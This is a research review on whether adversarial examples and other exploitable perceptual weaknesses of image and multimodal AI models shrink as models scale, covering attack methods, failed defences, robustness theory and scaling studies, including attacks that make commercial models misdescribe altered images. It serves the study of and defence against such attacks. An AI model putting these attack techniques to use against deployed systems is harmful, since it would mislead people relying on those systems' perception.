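# Do exploitable perceptual weaknesses of AI systems persist as capabilities grow?

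## What a perceptual weakness is and how it is measured

AI systems that process images, sound or sensor readings sometimes misinterpret things that people recognize easily. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person still sees a panda. They showed the altered photograph to three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all three described a dog.

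An error of this kind is a perceptual weakness if the system regularly misreads an input that people read correctly. The weakness is exploitable if someone can cause the error on purpose. Developers of driverless cars and content filters want to eliminate these weaknesses. Other people depend on them, because some protections work only as long as machines misread what humans can read, and such errors might conceivably serve as a last safeguard against a dangerous system. Both groups need to know whether the weaknesses persist as models grow.

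The panda photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it while people still read it correctly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likens such inputs to optical illusions for machines. A natural blind spot is a perceptual error that occurs on ordinary inputs without an attacker, as when a model regularly miscounts the objects in an unedited photograph. Spoofing acts earlier, on the sensor, by feeding it a false signal that it reports as real. For example, a satellite-navigation receiver that picks up a counterfeit signal reports a wrong position, and the error passes to every program that uses that position.

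These differences affect what a better model could fix. A better vision model might learn to recognise the altered panda, but a better route planner cannot work out the true position if it receives one false position and has nothing to check it against.

Natural blind spots and deliberate attacks also call for different tests. Researchers can find natural blind spots by trying enough ordinary inputs and counting the errors. Deliberate attacks look for the worst case, which ordinary testing can easily miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

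### The discovery and a decade of defences

The first clear cases came from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and found them for every network and image they tried. A classifier still identified about 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to 0%. The altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked both neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

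In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a leading classifier label a panda as a gibbon with a change no larger than the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store. They also tried adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs to classify them correctly. This reduced one digit classifier's error rate under their fast attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the attacked digits it still misclassified was 81.4%.

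Many other defences followed, and most failed under harder testing. Often the defence hid the clues an attacker follows but left the errors in place. OpenAI gives the example of a classifier that reports only its top answer instead of probabilities. The attacker learns less from each reply, but the classifier still misreads every image it misread before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hiding these clues. They got round six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training held up better. With its best-known form, a classifier still classified 47% of small photographs correctly when the attacker could shift each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range.

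Researchers then began to use adaptive attacks, which they design for the defence under test. The share of defence papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they selected. The original teams had often reused an attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to the new defence. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein ran a stronger standard test on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public ranking on that test and invited outsiders to add adaptive attacks, so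 that new defences would not just be tuned to the standard test.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini changes one character in the test code for a defence from a top security conference, and the defence's accuracy drops from 92% to 5% under attack. He counts over nine thousand papers in ten years and says the best results plateaued after 2020. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still call the small-change problem "largely unsolved" and add that the field has struggled even to explain why the errors exist.

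This history should lower confidence in reports that a new model resists attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower the measured figure without any change in the model.

### Budgets, access and success

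An attack result means little unless the reader knows the conditions under which the attack was run. Carlini and colleagues group these conditions into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, which together they call a threat model.

The usual limit on an attacker's capability is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to each pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if the distance between them is at most the budget, ε, and the model misreads x′. Researchers can either fix the budget and measure the resulting errors or look for the smallest budget that produces an error.

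The limit is meant to ensure that people still read the image correctly, but this is an assumption that researchers can test. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, set no numerical budget. They laid visible geometric patterns over photographs and asked six people to name the objects. The participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several classifiers fell sharply. The check was small, with 25 images per level, but many papers have none.

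Researchers dispute whether the standard budget is realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is too large, because even simple detectors notice changes of that size almost every time. Carlini and colleagues accept that small pixel changes are a poor match for real threats, where an attacker may be unable to edit pixels at all. They defend the measure on the grounds that a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. Some attacks do work outside the computer. OpenAI describes altered pictures that still fooled a classifier after they were printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone.

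A white-box attack uses the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attack works without them. Outsiders use black-box attacks on commercial models because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their main models private. Many of these attacks depend on transfer, where an input made to fool one model also fools another. White-box tests come closer to measuring the worst case, while black-box tests come closer to measuring what an outsider could do today. A low success rate in a black-box test may only mean that the attacker developed the inputs on a model too unlike the target.

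Two figures then summarise a classifier's performance under attack. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack makes wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose Model B is the successor to Model A, and both face the same attack on the same 100 images.

| | Correct before attack | Images the attack flips | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
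|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 27 | 27/90 = 30% | 63% |
| Model B | 98 | 28 | 28/98 = 28.6% | 70% |

Whether the weakness shrank depends on the measure. Robust accuracy rises by seven points, but the attack success rate hardly changes, and the number of flipped images goes up by one. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, provided that images misread at the start stay misread. If the attack had succeeded as often against Model B as against Model A, 30% of the time, Model B's robust accuracy would still have reached 68.6%. About 5.6 of the seven points therefore come from better reading of ordinary images, and only 1.4 from greater resistance to the attack. Those 1.4 points could be due to chance, because a rate of 30% measured on 90 images has a standard error of nearly five points.

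Attack success rate is a better measure than robust accuracy of whether an exploitable weakness persists. Robust accuracy may matter more to a user, because it includes every error.

For models that answer in free text, the attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack has its intended effect, and researchers have to decide what counts as that effect. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried to make each model describe a chosen second image, and used a language model to score how closely the description matched. With a passing mark of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, their attack on GPT-5 succeeded for 97% of images, but GPT-5's descriptions contained all three chosen keywords for only 22%. Human raters agreed with the automatic verdict in 93.7% of 300 cases, so most of the gap comes from how strict the rule is. When a targeted attack fails, the model may still have misread the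 image, recognizing neither the original object nor the intended one.

### What "scale" can mean

In claims that larger models are more or less robust, "larger" can refer to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training data, or the training computation, which grows with both. Inference compute is a separate quantity, the computation a model spends on one answer. A fixed model can use more of it, for example by reasoning longer. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that higher reasoning effort did not reliably defend against their attack.

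These quantities tend to rise together. Across the 36 vision models that Zimmerli and colleagues compared, training set size and model size had a correlation of 0.59. A trend line fitted to training set size alone will therefore include some of the effect of model size. The cleanest design varies one quantity and holds the others constant, which is affordable for small classifiers but very expensive for the largest models.

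General ability, meaning performance across many ordinary tasks, is different from all of these. It is often the only measure outsiders can compare, because companies seldom publish the size of their commercial models. High general ability does not guarantee robustness. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", because attacks could reduce a classifier's accuracy from better than human to the level of random guessing.

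### Three possible answers and a fair test

If perceptual weaknesses shrink as models grow, attack success rates at an equal budget should fall and stay low even after attackers adapt to the larger models. A rise in the smallest budget that fools a model would also be evidence that the weaknesses are shrinking.

If perceptual weaknesses persisted, attack success rates would either stay roughly level across model sizes, or drop when a new model appeared and recover once attackers adapted to it.

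The weaknesses could also change in character, with attacks succeeding less often through one kind of input, such as small pixel changes, but as often or more often through another, such as misleading words in a picture. Detecting this requires testing several kinds of attack on the same models, because a single benchmark would show only the decline.

A fair comparison tests every model with the same attack, budget, images and success rule. Otherwise a difference in the attack can be mistaken for a difference between the models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. One attack succeeded on 69.0% of inputs with GPT-4.1 nano and 68.6% with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 32.9% with GPT-5 nano and 47.4% with GPT-5 mini. The newer generation resisted the attack better, but within it the larger model, mini, did worse than nano.

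An attack's measured success rate depends on how strong the attack is, and attacks improve. Nie and colleagues tested the same ten frontier models with two earlier attacks, which succeeded 36.2% and 44.0% of the time on average, and with their own, which succeeded 77.1% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three attacks at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and measured success rates of 9%, 20% and 70%. At 8/255, none of the three exceeded 5%. A researcher who had used only the weakest attack, or only the smaller budget, would have called the model robust.

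Comparing figures from separate papers is even riskier. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that an attack called M-Attack succeeded on 96% of images with GPT-5, while Nie and colleagues found that it succeeded on 29.1% with the later GPT-5.4. This drop may not mean that the newer model is more robust, because the same two papers report 9% and 42.8%, respectively, for Claude 4.6 models, a large increase with no change of model generation. The two teams set up the attack with different stand-in models, which alone could account for much of the difference between their results.

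Using a fixed attack also introduces bias. Its designers tuned it on the models available at the time, so it may fail on a newer model only because that model is different from those. The best remedy is to run old and new attacks on both old and new models, and to compare each model under the strongest attack available for it. This is often impossible for commercial systems. Rando and colleagues note that companies update their models without announcement, so a researcher who tries a newer attack on an older model may be testing a different system under the same name.

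## What theory predicts about larger models

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and their explanations imply different effects of model size. If adversarial examples result from the geometry of images, they will persist in larger models. If they occur because small models have too few parameters, adding parameters should reduce them. Other explanations attribute them to the training data or to how a network stores what it has learned, in which case a larger model could be more or less vulnerable, depending on how developers train it.

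### High-dimensional geometry

An image with n pixel values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in an n-dimensional cube. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each class. When n is large, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its boundary. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to show that for some problems every classifier must have adversarial examples.

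Their theorem applies to any class whose region fills no more than half the cube. It depends on one property of the data, U, the greatest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube. U equals 1 for images scattered evenly and rises as they cluster. A random image from the class is then either already misread or within Euclidean distance r of an adversarial example, with a probability of at least

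1 − U × e^(−πr²) / (2πr)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) includes a small correction in the exponent.

If U is 1, the probability is at least 99.3% at a distance of 1. That distance is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, it changes each value by 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps. For a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 values, the same distance changes each value by about 0.7 of a step.

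The formula holds for every classifier, regardless of its number of parameters. If real images met the formula's assumptions, a larger model would be no safer than a small one, and a model that took in higher-resolution images would be less safe.

Real images cluster, however, and Shafahi and colleagues showed how much this matters by enlarging the 28 × 28 handwritten digits of MNIST, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary classifiers became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but the best robustness that any classifier could achieve stays the same. Doubling the width and height doubles the distance needed to fool every possible classifier, so the change per pixel is the same as before. Adversarially trained classifiers behaved much as this result predicts.

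Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets of almost equal dimension. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have 3,136 values, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 have 3,072. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the photographs being more complex. Photographs vary in more ways than digits do, so they cluster less and U is smaller. Input dimension alone therefore does not determine how vulnerable a classifier must be. The theorem is also weak under the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. For large images, it then gives no useful guarantee unless the class's region is a very small part of the cube.

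Later work gave further reason to doubt that adversarial examples are inevitable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that wherever a robust classifier exists, the data must sit in a small part of the input space. Human vision is such a classifier for natural images, which suggests that they sit in a small part of the space and that the impossibility results therefore don't apply to them. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the geometric effect from real datasets and concluded that it could not be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

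Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the clustering directly, using pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images. For the seed pictures at 96 × 96 pixels, their estimate implies that U is at least about e^80,000. The exponential term meant to offset U is only about e^−9 for the largest changes they considered typical. The guaranteed probability is therefore far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about such images.

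Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 networks, built from four architectures and trained at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. Higher resolution made the attacks easier, as the geometric theory predicts, even though the theory's proof does not apply in this setting. On the seed images, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool an adversarially trained EfficientNet network 90% of the time fell about thirtyfold between the lowest and highest resolution. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

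### Fragile patterns in the data

Developers usually train a classifier for accuracy alone, so it will use any pattern that predicts the right label, whether or not people can see it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many adversarial examples come from such patterns. In the paper's terms, a pattern is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average. It is robust if that correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make, and non-robust if an attacker can cancel or reverse it. On this view, the model has learned a real but fragile pattern in the data.

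In one experiment, they trained a new classifier on images that looked mislabelled to people. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that an ordinary classifier read it as another class, then labelled it as that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They tested the new classifier on ordinary, correctly labelled images. With randomly chosen labels, it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still reached 43.7%. It must have learned from the invisible changes, so those changes carry real information about the classes.

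In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained model to rebuild the training images so that they kept mainly the patterns that model relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy. When they rebuilt the images with an ordinary model instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

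If this explanation is right, adding parameters alone will not help. A larger model trained for accuracy could even learn more of the fragile patterns, because they improve its score. More data of the same kind would contain the same patterns. Training that penalises their use, as adversarial training does, should still work, and the theory doesn't rule out that large models benefit more from it than small ones.

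The theory also explains why attacks transfer between models, since different models trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the harshly mislabelled images. Those that learned most from the images were also the most easily fooled by attacks made for the original model. But the explanation is incomplete, as they acknowledge, since Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues did not test how the effect changes with model size.

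### The law of robustness

One theory does include the number of parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. When this constant is low, a small change to an image cannot change the output much.

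Take n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters. If the model fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√(nd/p)

With n training examples of input dimension d, a model with about n parameters can fit the data, but its sensitivity is then at least of order √d. A smooth fit, with sensitivity near 1, takes about n times d parameters. Between these extremes, quadrupling the parameters halves the minimum sensitivity. These estimates leave out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and on how far the training error falls below the noise level.

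The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, each plus or minus one. In high dimensions, a function with a low Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that any one such function matches all the labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. One is therefore likely to match all the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to give the law.

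The result has three main assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, so that the input does not fully determine them. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and small changes to them must produce small changes in the function. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions, or be a mixture of groups that do. Bubeck and Sellke argue that this last assumption can hold even when images lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension, in which case d is the dimension of the surface.

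Their estimate for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs with about 200,000 pixel values each, depends heavily on that choice of d. Multiplying the two numbers gives 2.8 × 10^12 parameters. Bubeck and Sellke guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude lower than the pixel count, which lowers the requirement to between 10^10 and 10^11. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10^8 to 10^9 parameters, so there may have been no robust ImageNet models simply because nobody had built one large enough.

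They also cite a measurement of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet, though they doubt that it suits their purpose. The table shows what each figure would imply, ignoring the factors left out of the formula.

| Assumed dimension d | Parameters for a smooth fit (nd) | √(nd/p) for a model with 10^9 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (every pixel value) | 2.8 × 10^12 | 53 |
| 2,000 (two orders of magnitude lower) | 2.8 × 10^10 | 5.3 |
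| 40 (the cited measurement) | 5.6 × 10^8 | 0.75 |

If the dimension is 40, networks of the time were already large enough, so their lack of robustness would need another explanation. Bubeck and Sellke call this part of their paper "highly speculative", and the spread in the table supports that description.

Earlier experiments with MNIST offer one rough check of the law. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law suggests that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. This is a loose match, but much closer than the old rule of one parameter per training example, which gives tens of thousands.

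Even where the law holds, size is necessary but not sufficient for smoothness, because the law sets a minimum for sensitivity but no maximum. A large network can represent very sensitive functions as well as smooth ones, and ordinary training may find a sensitive one. Developers also tend to enlarge the dataset along with the model. If n and p both grow tenfold, nd/p does not change, and if the images also have higher resolution, it may rise. The law would be consistent with what Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found when they raised the resolution and kept the architectures the same.

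Another gap is that the law concerns a model's fit to its training data, whereas robust accuracy concerns new images. Bubeck and Sellke call the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026) prove part of it in *Does Order Matter*. They show that, for small enough perturbation budgets, a smooth model that fits its training labels more closely than the noise level must have a larger error under attack on new data than on the training data. This is because no model can predict the noise in labels it was not trained on. Adding parameters to make the model smoother does not remove this difference in error.

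Large size is also not always necessary. The law no longer applies if a developer stops training once the fit reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that earlier experiments had already found this kind of early stopping to help. Copying a large network's behaviour into a small one does not avoid the law, because the small network remains subject to almost the same limit.

Later work has extended the law and identified some of its limits. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves it for a common family of two-layer networks without capping the size of the parameters. Three-layer networks do need the cap, because Bubeck and Sellke built one without it that violates the law. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes several other assumptions, including isoperimetry and the independence of the training examples.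 For arbitrary data, More and colleagues work with a lower bound of order n^(1/d), which does not depend on the number of parameters. With ImageNet's 14 million images and a dimension of 2,000, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound is hardly a constraint. The requirement for many parameters therefore depends on images having roughly the structure that Bubeck and Sellke assume.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which studies models that learn a task from examples in their input, predicts more directly that size helps. In its theory, the number of extra examples needed to withstand an attack grows with the square of the attack's strength. In a synthetic test, the multiplier on that square fell from about 1,195 to 675 as the model's capacity rose from 16 to 256 units. Each doubling of capacity reduced the multiplier by less than the one before, from 223 for the first to 62 for the last. The trend favours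 larger models, but the improvement is slow, and the task did not involve real images.

### Superposition

A network represents what it detects in an image as a pattern of activity across its internal units. Researchers often treat each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of these activities. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates those that overlap with it.

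Interference does little harm on ordinary images, where only a few features are active at once, but an attack can activate many. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the attack raises each of them by 0.1, the target rises by 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.005. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

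Gorton and Lewis first trained very small networks to squeeze 100 features through 20 internal units. By changing how often the features occurred, they could control how many the network tried to store. Networks that stored more features, and so had more superposition, were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features stored per dimension. Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Superposition can't be measured directly in a real network, so they instead measured how accurately a second network could break ResNet18's activity down into separate features. The breakdown was more accurate for the more robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18 and watch what happened to its robustness, so the causal evidence that superposition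 affects robustness comes only from the small networks.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026; first appeared in 2025) uses a synthetic task in which the correct answer is known after any change to the input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. Adding classes while keeping the dimensions fixed steadily lowered robust accuracy. How often attacks transferred between two networks depended on how similarly the networks arranged their features. The transfer rate rose from 5% when the training data left the arrangement free to 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

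Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had 2 dimensions for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, the overlap between the stored classes predicted the side effects of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation dropped to 0.16. Attacks on the wider version still succeeded, so something other than overlap between the output classes must also make real classifiers vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not required for it.

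In theory, interference in larger models depends mainly on the ratio of features to dimensions. A wider network that stores the same features should have less interference, but larger models also tend to learn more features. If the number of features grows as fast as the number of dimensions, the crowding remains, and if it grows faster, the crowding gets worse. At the output of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, more than 128,000 possible word pieces share 4,096 dimensions, or about 31 per dimension, compared with about two classes per dimension in the smaller ResNet18. These counts show that a larger model is not necessarily less crowded, though they cover only the last step of each model and are weak evidence about the features inside.

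Gorton and Lewis are more pessimistic. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, so removing it to make the network more robust also makes the network less capable. If they are right, competition for general ability will work against robustness at every model size. Neither team tested this by varying the overall size of an image model.

### The dimension of a machine's concepts

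*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) returns to geometry but measures the model instead of the data. It considers all the images that a network labels as a given class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. If this set extends in nearly every direction of image space, then any other image, including a picture of a dog, is close to one that the network would confidently call a cat.

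To estimate the dimension of the set, they drew many samples from it and calculated how much the samples vary in each independent direction. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. It is 3 when three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, but only 1.4 when the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, because one direction dominates. They applied the same measure to real photographs of each class.

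| Model and images | Pixel values | Dimension of real photographs | Dimension of what the model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | more than 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | more than 135,000 |

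CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, learned from a huge set of captioned pictures rather than a fixed list of classes. Salvatore and colleagues measured the size of the set of images that match a given caption in CLIP far more closely than ordinary photographs do. Images sampled from these sets looked like noise, and the set for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". In this case, at least, a much larger and more varied training set did not bring the model's concepts closer to human ones.

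Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of their developers had trained for a low dimension. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the dimension was between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, and the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71%, a few classes had dimensions of 80 to 140, and some of their samples were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer. The most robust networks still averaged about 25 times the dimension of real photographs.

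That comparison probably overstates how far the networks are from people, because Salvatore and colleagues measured only photographs in a dataset. A person would also accept drawings, oddly coloured images and grainy pictures as cats. The correlation across the 18 networks does not depend on the human figure, but the networks differ in several ways at once, so a lower dimension could be a result of robust training rather than the reason it works.

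Training can change the dimension of the set of images a model accepts, though not the number of pixels. Under this theory, a large model could therefore be robust, provided that training shrinks that set. The theory does not predict whether adding parameters or data would shrink it, and Salvatore and colleagues did not vary model size separately.

### What theory leaves to experiment

Fragile patterns and superposition are hard to tell apart as explanations because both account for transfer. Gorton and Lewis also offer their own explanation of the mislabelled training set, which is that the invisible changes activate mixtures of genuinely useful features that a new network can learn from. The predictions differ more clearly if researchers widen a network without changing its training data or the number of features it stores. The wider network should be more robust if superposition is the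 main cause, because its features are less crowded, but about as easy to fool if the main cause is fragile patterns in the data. Both explanations could also be true, with attacks exploiting whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

Under the conditions of the law of robustness, a model with far fewer than nd parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly, however its developers train it. But no theorem discussed here shows that large models must keep the weakness on real photographs, or that they will be free of it. Scaling experiments are therefore needed to measure how robustness changes with parameters, data and training computation.

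All of these theories also concern small changes to an input, so they have little bearing on sensor spoofing or on a misleading sign placed in a scene, which people can also see.

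## Scaling experiments on image classifiers

### Visible alterations

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 existing image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to about 22 billion images. They used six kinds of visible alteration: random shifts in colour and brightness, overlaid circles, overlaid polygons, objects moved onto artificial backgrounds, damage such as noise and blur, and artistic versions of familiar objects, such as paintings and embroidery. They averaged the attack success rate within each kind and then across the six.

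They then fitted a straight line to the success rate against the logarithm of the training set size:

success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log10(training images)

The line gives about 36% at 1.2 million images and 23% at 22 billion. An 18,000-fold increase in data therefore removes little more than a third of the successful attacks. Model size has a steeper line:

success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log10(parameters)

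The line for parameter count gives a success rate of about 21% at 10^9 parameters, 7% at 10^10 and −6% at 10^11. A success rate can't be negative, so the line cannot hold much beyond the sizes tested. It already fails for PaliGemma, the largest of the 36 models at 2.9 billion parameters, where it gives about 14% but the measured average is about 32%. PaliGemma also had the largest training set, and the line for training set size gives 23%. PaliGemma wasn't designed for this task, so Zimmerli and colleagues had to add a classification layer, which may explain part of the difference.

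Because of the 0.59 correlation between training set size and model size, each line includes some of the other's effect. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log10(training images) − 12.53 × log10(parameters)

For a fixed model size, ten times as much data now lowers the success rate by only half a point. About 2.7 points of the 3.2-point drop in the first line came from model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The effect of size hardly changes.

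The four DINOv2 models show the effect of size more clearly, because they all learned from the same 142 million images. As the number of parameters rises from 23 million to 87 million, 306 million and 1.1 billion, the average attack success rate falls from 32.6% to 22.1%, 12.6% and 10.3%. Size clearly helped, but the last step, which nearly quadrupled the number of parameters, lowered the rate by only 2.3 points, compared with 9.5 for the step before.

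The closest comparison for data is between two CLIP models of the same size from one series. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2.5 billion images lowered the success rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. Another CLIP model of that size, trained on 2 billion images from a different mix of sources, had a rate of 18.5%. The choice of images, or some other difference in training, mattered more here than the number of images.

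### Why DINOv2 did better with less data

The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest success rate of the 36 models. Two SigLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, had rates of about 16% and 19% despite training on roughly 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's lower rate to curation, the deliberate selection of training images. They suspect that images and captions collected from the web are lower quality, so models learn less from each image. Their separate lines for web-collected and other datasets support this. At a billion images, the web-collected line is about 6.6 points higher.

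Curation is a plausible explanation, but these models also differ in architecture and training method, and the study did not train one method on both curated and uncurated images. Six of the 36 models were trained only on the standard ImageNet set of 1.2 million images, and their success rates ranged from about 22% to 66%. The best of them, Swin-L, did about as well as the data line predicts for a model trained on 22 billion images.

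DINOv2's lead also depends on the type of alteration. With circles laid over the image, attacks succeeded 13% of the time against the largest DINOv2 model and 36% to 40% against the two SigLIP models. With artistic versions of objects, they succeeded 18% of the time against DINOv2 and 4% to 5% against SigLIP. The 22 billion web images used to train SigLIP probably include many paintings and sketches, so such pictures may have been more familiar to it than to DINOv2.

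Filtering training images for quality can create a weakness. Attacks with the heaviest circle pattern succeeded 88% of the time against a CLIP model trained on 2 billion filtered images, compared with 83% against a model of the same size trained on 400 million images. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

Their human test compared people with five models at choosing among ten options. Under the heaviest polygon pattern, people were correct 93.3% of the time and a mid-sized DINOv2 model 86.5%. An ordinary ResNet-50, an older network with 26 million parameters, was correct only 26.2% of the time, but it reached 87.2% after further training on images with a lighter pattern. Targeted training therefore brought a small network to about the same accuracy as DINOv2, which is larger and was trained on a larger dataset. The benefit carried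 over to new shapes and rotations, but much less to new colours.

The gap of about six points between people and the best of these five models is uncertain because, with 25 images per level, one mistake changed a person's score by four points. The test also left out the largest DINOv2 model, which had resisted these patterns best.

### Worst-case attacks on ordinarily trained models

Zimmerli and colleagues applied the same alterations to every model and did not search for the alteration that would harm each one most. They say future work should test whether their trends hold for white-box attacks.

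Other results suggest that the trends do not hold. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports attacks on the small, base and large DINOv2 models. Without a defence, every attack reduced all three models' mean average precision, an accuracy score out of 100%, to below 1.6%. The large model has about 13 times as many parameters as the small one, a difference that had cut the success rate of visible alterations from 33% to 13% but gave no useful protection against these attacks.

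*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that pre-training on large collections of unaltered images did not improve robustness either. When each pixel could change by 1% of the brightness range, robust accuracy fell to about 0% for every ordinarily trained model. Some models resisted smaller changes better. At one lower limit, a vision transformer, the type of network that DINOv2 also uses, kept 48.1% robust accuracy, while a compact older network kept 6.1%. Raising the limit modestly removed that advantage.

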